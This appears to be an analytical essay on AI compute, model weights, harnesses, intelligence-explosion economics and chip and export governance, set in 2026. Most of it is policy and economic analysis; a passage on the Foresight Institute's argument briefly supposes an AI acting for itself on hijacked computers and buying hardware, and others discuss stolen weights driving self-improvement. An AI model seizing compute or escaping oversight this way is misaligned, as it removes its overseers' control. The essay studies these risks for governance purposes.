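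Two months later SpaceX, which had bought xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with its more than 220,000 chips, to Anthropic (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but in the first quarter it grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, and it did not have enough computing power to serve its customers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

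Anthropic had the staff, models and customers to use those chips, and was willing to pay $15 billion a year for them. xAI apparently had no use for them that was worth as much to SpaceX. Chips alone had not made xAI Anthropic's equal, but xAI had not necessarily failed. It was still training its next model, Grok 5, on Colossus 2, and SpaceX may have wanted a steady income before selling shares.

A laboratory can also lose skilled staff more easily than weights, since it keeps a model that someone copies but loses the work of an engineer who resigns. It can hire a replacement if it has the money, as Meta's hiring shows, though usually from a rival. Judging by Meta and xAI, anyone who can spend tens of billions of dollars can get close to the frontier in one or two years. Few governments or companies could spend that much, and neither Meta nor xAI had a clear lead over the older laboratories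 by the summer of 2026.

### One model, two scores

A laboratory's engineers also write the harness, the software around the model. Its effect is usually hard to measure, because companies tend to improve their models and their harnesses at the same time. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that sets tests for AI, ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, with the same weights in both.

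The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and confirmed that people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished. The test measures how efficiently an AI learns as well as whether it finishes, so an AI that gets through a game by trying everything does badly.

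ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

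A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the two harnesses differ in what they carry from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes. If the model discovers that a red block opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have to discover it again later. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can continue from them.

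Retaining its earlier work also made the model faster and cheaper. On cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

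TNW also corrects a comparison it had published. Many reports contrasted Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. Switching to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by another 37 points. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the total gain came from the model and how much from the harness, because ARC Prize's report gives no score for Sol with the Provider Adapter. A weaker model might gain much less from remembering its reasoning if that reasoning was poor.

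Astra's capability on this test therefore depends on both its weights and the harness they run in. Someone who stole the weights and ran them in a simple harness might conclude that the model fails more than a third of the test, while OpenAI's customers could get almost perfect results from the same weights.

It seems partly right to say that the Provider Adapter only removes a handicap. The people who played these games had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while the model loses most of that memory under the Standard harness. On this view, the ability was already in the weights, and the lower score understated it. But any model that works for hours needs some system for deciding what to keep, and someone has to build it.

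ARC Prize prefers the harder Standard harness, where the model itself has to select what information to keep. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the test under those conditions, and using the same harness for every company's model makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize described Astra as a step change but did not claim it was AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

### A harness is easy to copy

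The two scores show that someone with a copy of the weights can still lack much of the capability. This supports the capacity claim less than it might seem to, because a harness is ordinary software. ARC Prize's code for running the test is open source and documents both harnesses, so an engineer who had Astra's weights but not OpenAI's memory features would at least know what to build. The work would cost very little compared with a training run.

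The public code does not contain everything, because it uses features that OpenAI designed, and these preserve reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. If OpenAI also trained Astra to work well with its own method of condensing conversations, the same code might help another company's model less.

This problem is smaller for open-weight models, because whoever runs them can see and store their reasoning. Users of Kimi K3, for example, can pass its earlier reasoning back to it without Moonshot's help.

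A capable model can write parts of its own harness. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would move. It then checked its predictions against what happened. A person who copied such a model would need less of the original laboratory's engineering to use it well.

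This ease of copying makes tests before an open release less reassuring. A better harness might fix some of the problems with time limits and tools that held gpt-oss back in simulated attacks, without changing the weights. If Astra had been an open-weight model and its developer had tested it only in the Standard harness, the reported score would have been 62.7%, and anyone who had downloaded the model could later have raised that to nearly 100% by installing better software.

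## If a released system could improve itself

In 2025 Meta had plenty of chips but had to pay huge sums for people who knew how to use them well. An AGI that could do AI research would change this, because a copy would include much of that skill. If a laboratory published such a system, or a thief stole it, the new owners could use it to build a better version, which might be better at research too, and so on. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. In 1964 he wrote that the first machine smarter than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

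If people with a leaked copy could have the system improve itself on hardware they already had, a single leak would give them every later version as well as the current one. But if each improvement needed more chips than they had, they would soon be stuck with something close to what they first copied.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how such an explosion might unfold, on a blog they both wrote for. They had long disagreed about this, and Yudkowsky had answered objections from Hanson and others in an early web page, *Singularity Analysis*. It drew on his design for a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself.

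Yudkowsky thought that intelligence might depend on a few deep insights. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts, yet only people build spacecraft. A small project that found the missing insights might therefore produce an AI that went from unimpressive to overwhelming very quickly, because the AI could improve the process that was improving it. The project would not need a large economy behind it.

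Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from accumulating many useful pieces of knowledge, more than any small team can gather. People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years, but no single workshop has outgrown the rest of the world. A project with a promising AI would still do best to buy or copy most of what it needed, and its rivals would copy its improvements. He expected AI to make growth much faster, but across a whole economy rather than within one project.

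Modern AI fits parts of both views. The transformer is simple enough to describe in one paper, and one general training method teaches a model both law and programming, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But as Hanson would have predicted, the models learn from trillions of words that other people wrote, they need enormous computing clusters, and competitors have usually matched each advance within months or a couple of years.

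Neither of them had in mind a system that absorbs much of an economy's knowledge and then fits on a disk. Hanson's argument gives good reason to doubt that a small project starting from nothing would overtake everyone, but less reason to doubt that a thief would, because the thief would get the accumulated knowledge along with the file.

### What happens if the software comes last

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular argument that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. The argument was that computing power greater than the brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would then need at most two more decades to write the software.

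Anders Sandberg doubts the second step in the summary of his talk *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved in proportion. Some research has to happen in sequence because nobody can design the next experiment until the last one finishes, so ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand do in ten.

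They concluded that the speed of the change depends on whether the hardware or the software comes last. If hardware is the limit, the first AGI will need about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving them little to run more copies. Progress will at first be no faster than the supply of hardware, so other people will have some warning. If software is the limit, hardware will have kept getting cheaper, and whoever finds the right program can run a great many copies at once. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang".

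Suppose the computing power that a project can afford doubles every *T* years. If the software arrives *d* years after the project could first afford to run one copy, the project can run

2<sup>*d*/*T*</sup> copies.

If hardware capacity doubles every two years and the delay is twenty years, 1,024 copies could run on the first day. Sandberg considered this late, sudden version more dangerous, because society would be unprepared and the developers would have strong reasons to skimp on safety to be first. He mentioned slowing hardware improvement as one remedy, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

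AI in 2026 looks more limited by hardware, since the leading laboratories spend as much as they can on chips and still run short. But another kind of overhang remains, because the chips used to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the number is in the millions. This overhang requires a cluster, so a thief with eight chips would not have it.

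### Thinking and experimenting

Even a million AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and testing a new way of training a model takes chips. So it matters how far better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A common formula for research output, with labour and computing given equal shares, is

*Y* = (½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

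*L* is research labour, whether by people or AI, *K* is the computing available for experiments, and *Y* is the pace at which algorithms improve. If *σ* = 0.5, then *ρ* = −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 2*LK* / (*L* + *K*).

Start with *L* = *K* = 1, which gives *Y* = 1, and add AI labour without adding any chips for experiments.

| Research labour | Pace if *σ* = 0.5 | Pace if *σ* = 1 | Pace if *σ* = 2 |
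|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour can only double the pace of research, because experiments still have to wait for chips to run them. With an elasticity above 1, extra labour can always make up for missing experiments, so the pace has no ceiling. The ceiling limits the speed of research but not what it can eventually achieve, so a laboratory working at double speed would still make ten years of progress in five.

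How much an organisation gains also depends on whether it is short of labour or computing. When *σ* = 0.5, unlimited labour multiplies its pace by 1 + *K*/*L*. An organisation with ten times as much computing per unit of labour as in the example can therefore go 11 times as fast. A university group with a tenth as much computing per unit of labour gets only 10% faster, however many AI researchers it runs. A released system that can do AI research would therefore most help an organisation with many chips and too few good researchers, which was roughly Meta's position in 2025.

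### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If a laboratory responds by using much more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

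That simple comparison gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. But experiments have also become larger, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the laboratory's largest training runs. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

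Whitfill and Wu set out what each answer would imply. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms, they assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>*φ*</sup>*F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>*λ*</sup>.

Here *F* combines computing and labour as in the formula above, *θ* is a constant, *λ* is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and *φ* is lower when new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips and an elasticity above 1, progress explodes if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which is possible given the mixed evidence available. With an elasticity below 1, it explodes only if *φ* alone is greater than 1. If *φ* were that high, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

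The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and from it they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

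### Forethought's replies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months earlier, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought answered the general argument about scarce computing. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7.

With equal shares and *L* = *K* = 1, the ceiling for any elasticity below 1 is

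2<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>.

An elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about 5, but the ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. It is 32 at 0.83 and 1,024 at 0.91, so a modest error in the elasticity can change the answer from a brief speed-up to something close to an explosion.

Davidson thinks that figures from manufacturing set the ceiling too low. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. AI researchers can also often test an idea on a small model or stop a failing run early, while a washing-machine factory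 has nothing like a small-scale experiment.

He also argues that computing is the wrong thing to hold fixed, because when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. He considers the objection that only experiments near the frontier matter. He replies that progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

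That last reply is his best, but it does not show that small experiments are enough. Total spending on research computing rose enormously over the same years, and small tests could have missed the value of the methods that Gundlach and colleagues found to help mainly at large scale.

Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone would produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. He expects the shortage of chips to matter mainly in the later stages. Eth and Davidson had earlier argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback from automated research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad considers such assumptions about growth poorly supported in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

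### The same path, but slower

The debate about elasticity mostly concerns what a leading laboratory could do with its chips. Someone with a stolen copy has the same software but fewer chips, and Whitfill and Wu's equation gives a simple answer for this case.

Once AI does nearly all the research, chips supply both inputs, since they run the experiments and the AI researchers. An owner with 1/*R* of the laboratory's chips gets 1/*R* as many experiments and 1/*R* as much labour, and therefore 1/*R* of the combined input *F*. Starting from the same software, this owner goes through the same series of improvements, but

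*R*<sup>*λ*</sup> times as slowly.

Suppose a thief has a hundredth of the laboratory's chips. If AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, *λ* = 1, and the thief needs more than eight years to match a month of the laboratory's progress. If *λ* = 0.5, duplicated work reduces the laboratory's advantage, and the thief needs ten months. The number of chips therefore determines who reaches a given capability first. These times don't depend on the elasticity, which helps to determine whether progress accelerates.

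This calculation probably overstates what the thief could do, because it leaves out the computing power needed to train each new model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats training as a bottleneck separate from experiments and from running the AI researchers. A thief who discovers a better training method still has to pay for a training run before anyone can use the result.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, focuses on the chips that run automated researchers. Earlier models usually treated many weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of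 work it does per chip.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 that a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Capability exceeds its own threshold by a much wider margin. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He assumes that neither experiments nor training runs are a bottleneck.

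The thief might try to close the gap by getting more chips. Runpod's $72-an-hour machine can handle 16 conversations with Kimi K3 at once, which works out to about $4.50 an hour each. If each copy of an AGI that size could do work worth $20 an hour, the thief could spend the profit on renting more machines, and the number of copies would grow quickly until customers or chips ran out. But Toby Ord has suggested that the first AGI may need so much computation for each task that it costs more than a human employee, which would leave no profit to reinvest.

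In a related argument, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* says that an AI acting for itself would usually do better to sell what it does best and buy improved hardware from specialists than to invent everything alone. It also argues that an AI running on hijacked computers probably couldn't devote more than a tenth of its resources to basic research. An AI that traded this way would depend on the wider economy, much as Hanson expected, and its suppliers might notice what it was doing.

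A slower thief could still do harm. The laboratory might stop for six months to test a control method, as in Bostrom's example, while the thief carries on. The thief could also copy any improvements the laboratory published. And people who only want to make one dangerous thing do not need to get ahead of the laboratory.

### How little hardware might be enough

All of this assumes that AGI will keep needing large clusters. The best evidence that it might not is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can use 700.

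Nobody knows how much computation it would take to match the brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith found estimates of between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough. Drexler used the same figure for his comparison. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, one chip that costs about $30,000 is fast enough to do the brain's work and lacks only the right program.

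A brain working at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in thirty years of learning, since thirty years is about a billion seconds. DeepSeek used more than three times as many to train V3. At $2 an hour and full speed, an H100 would perform the brain's 10<sup>24</sup> operations for about $530,000, and many chips together could do it in weeks.

Most of what produces a person's intelligence evolved before the person was born. Sceptics will raise this as an objection, but it supports the software assumption. Evolution's long search corresponds to discovering the program, and someone who copies a finished program doesn't have to repeat the search. The result of the search is also small, since the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte and only part of it concerns the brain.

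A program may need a lot of memory as well as speed. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If a program had to store one byte for each, it would need the memory of 1,250 H100s, even if a single chip could do the arithmetic. It might well manage with far less, since nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power, but not how to write the program or whether a program on ordinary chips could use as little.

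The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the company Numenta, is building an open-source system called Monty based on a theory of how the brain's cortex works. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a discussion on the project's forum, Viviane Clay says that Monty does not need prohibitive amounts of money or computing power, and that the project shares its source code and training data as well as the finished models. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect one well-meaning organisation to keep control of a powerful technology, so she prefers to let everyone study it and prepare defences.

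Clay also says that Monty is nowhere near replacing anyone's job, so it is evidence of what some researchers hope to do, not of what they can do. Another participant objected that the public can rent even the most expensive server for a few hundred dollars an hour but has no access to production lines. Clay agreed that many applications would need robots, which not everyone can get.

The computation needed to run a system might also fall after its release. If better algorithms cut it by a factor of 3.2 a year, the estimate for inference mentioned earlier, a system that needed 1,000 chips on release would need one about six years later. The release would do little for most people at first, but nobody could reverse it before the system could run on a single machine.

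If AGI ran on one chip, a laboratory with 220,000 chips could run 220,000 times as many copies as a person with one. But that person would still have AGI, and a group with a few hundred chips could run as many AI researchers as a major laboratory employs human ones. The shortage of chips would still affect who led AI development, but it would no longer prevent anyone from taking part.

### What AI already adds to research

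Laboratories now use AI in their own research, so there is some evidence on how fast the feedback works. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI coding agents cost almost nothing a day in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. An outsider could afford $600, which pays for about eight hours on the eight chips that run K3, but spending that much every working day for each of a thousand researchers would cost about $150 million a year.

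The most detailed assessment, by METR, came out on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

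METR saw no evidence that a lack of chips, data or new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

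In interviews and informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed questions, so the new figure also deserves some doubt.

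If it were accurate, the formula with 12 units of labour and an elasticity of 0.5 would give a pace of 1.85, close to the 1.9 that METR measured, and Anthropic would already be near the ceiling. But the match may be a coincidence. If the staff were only four times as productive, an elasticity of 1 would give a pace of 2, with no ceiling. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout. METR was sure that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but that does not show what would have happened with a fixed number of chips, which is what a thief might have.

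People still direct the work. METR was told that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. CSET notes that observers disagree about whether using AI this way is the start of Good's feedback loop or just the use of another tool. The answer could change soon, since METR saw some signs that AI would do more of the work on its own.

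On this evidence, the open models available in November 2026 could not drive self-improvement outside the largest laboratories. Someone who downloads one still needs skilled researchers to direct it, and the model is weaker than the unreleased ones Anthropic's staff were using. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is very rough, but with *R* = 10,000, even a *λ* of 0.5 would make the outsider 100 times slower.

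A small experiment supports this. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. Newer models might do better, and that record was already highly optimised, so further gains were hard for anyone to find.

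Unlike an ordinary user, another large laboratory, such as Meta or DeepSeek, already has researchers and chips. With an open model as good as the one Anthropic used in late 2026, it could get similar help. It would still be behind, and the delay would matter more than before. If the frontier is moving twice as fast, a model that is six months behind lacks what used to be a year of progress.

Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of risk, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything they do inside its own development work. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point, but Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report as showing that it probably had.

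## Which ingredient the law should control

Anthropic set that threshold for itself and can change it. A government that wants a firmer rule has to attach it to something officials can find, such as a file, a training run, a shipment of chips or a company. The best choice depends on what AGI turns out to be. The file matters most if copying it gives someone most of the capability. Otherwise, officials may do better to watch the chips.

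### Weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and required a licence to send them the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Weights that a developer had published were exempt. The exemption mattered little at the time, because even the largest Llama 3.1 model had taken only about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it.

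The rule on weights depended on the software assumption, because denying someone a file achieves little if they couldn't do much with it. But the exemption for open models would have let a foreign company that was refused a closed model wait for an equally good open one. AISI now estimates that wait at four to seven months for hacking. An American export rule also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model. If the capacity claim is right, the limits on chips would have accounted for most of the framework's effect. The framework controlled both weights and chips, so it allowed for either view.

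Because the framework never took effect, the US did not place a frontier model itself under export controls until June 2026, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objects that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

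The department later reversed its decision, but an article in Lawfare argues that users around the world had lost trust that would be hard to rebuild. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with no risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights so that they could control their own fate.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic's customers used the models on computers that Anthropic controlled. No government could have switched off Kimi K3 in the same way. People who worry about misuse will see that as a drawback of open weights, but a hospital in another country that depends on a model might see it as an advantage.

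### Training runs

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models sold or given away in Europe and imposes the strictest duties on those with the largest training runs. All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, unless they release the models under a free and open-source licence.

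The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The last duty has little effect when anyone can download the weights. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers that broke them.

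A rough calculation shows how arbitrary the threshold can be. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a third as many operations as the threshold. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold, but post-training also counts. K3 would have crossed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as V4-Pro used.

The threshold treats training compute as a good measure of what a finished model can do. Heavy use of inference makes it a worse one. By Ord's rule of thumb, inference counts for 0.7 as much as pre-training on a logarithmic scale, so a model trained with a tenth as much computation can catch up if it gets

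10<sup>1/0.7</sup> ≈ 27

times as much inference. A developer could stop at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below the threshold, and still offer the performance of a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup>. If it publishes the weights, its users decide how much inference to pay for, and the developer may never find out.

Better algorithms weaken the threshold too. If the computation needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations now will take about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years. The Commission can also treat a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none. The threshold is therefore most useful for choosing which models to examine first. It is a poor guide to danger if a model's ability depends mainly on the chips that run it.

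### Chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the best-known case for regulating chips, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons. It is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone can copy a file. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and know their speed. Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI.

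Detection still works for the largest clusters because they use so much power. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, not counting the cooling. But someone can run K3 on eight chips in one machine, and smugglers have moved far more chips than that. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that Congress may pass with the annual defence bill, is meant to make chips easier to trace. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said any chip leaving the country should carry a tag showing where it goes.

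Excluding buyers has proved harder because they can rent computing power abroad. Since 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries including China. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that an operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let the department require licences for remote use itself when that use poses a serious risk.

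A government also has to want to exclude the buyer. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is 430 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced model it could sell to China. Two companies with approval to buy, Tencent and Alibaba, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

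Officials can still count chips, but better algorithms keep changing what a given number of chips can do. Because few companies supply chips, rules on them are easier to enforce but also easier to lobby against. Eastland recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, led a successful campaign to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

Nvidia may not succeed again, because on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval the three bills needed agreed to include them in the final defence bill. The three are the Chip Security Act; the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking equipment; and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban these sales and remote access, while Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*,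 says the ban would last at least 18 months. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

Chip controls depend on the capacity claim. They delay a rival that has the code but lacks the hardware, and they seem to have delayed DeepSeek. According to an article in Just Security, they can delay rivals without determining who leads in AI. If AGI can run on a few ordinary chips, the controls will fail because the world already has millions of those chips. Even if AGI needs large clusters, controls on large purchases won't stop someone who only needs to run one copy for a day.

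### The dispute over Kimi K3

Within days of K3's launch on 16 July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The options had been under discussion since 2025, according to an Axios report summarised in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. They included putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for them. Commerce officials had drafted rules by the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them.

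Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that the government would discourage the use of Chinese models through legal uncertainty instead of a formal ban. In his view, it needed to create enough legal risk that banks and other regulated companies would avoid the models, but not so much that the large cloud companies would stop hosting them and start-ups would turn to less reputable hosts.

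Nvidia's open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July with 25 companies and groups as its first signatories. The signatories accepted that open weights carry real risks, but said that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. They asked the government to address unlawful copying through targeted laws, without restricting distillation in general.

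They also asked it to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. These requests fit the capacity claim, since the signatories evidently expected that smaller companies would need help beyond open weights to benefit.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He opposed a ban on open weights. He said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain military superiority or repress its own people. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes its models, and he thought the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services could use. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious faults.

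He proposed three measures:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling;
- deter distillation on an industrial scale;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones.

The first two measures follow from the capacity claim. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than America without American chips, and that distillation lets it partly make up for having fewer. Testing matters more if the software assumption is right, because a dangerous model can then do harm wherever someone runs it. The two views are consistent because he applies them to different threats. But he admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's participation. He thinks China might take part, at least to prevent biological weapons.

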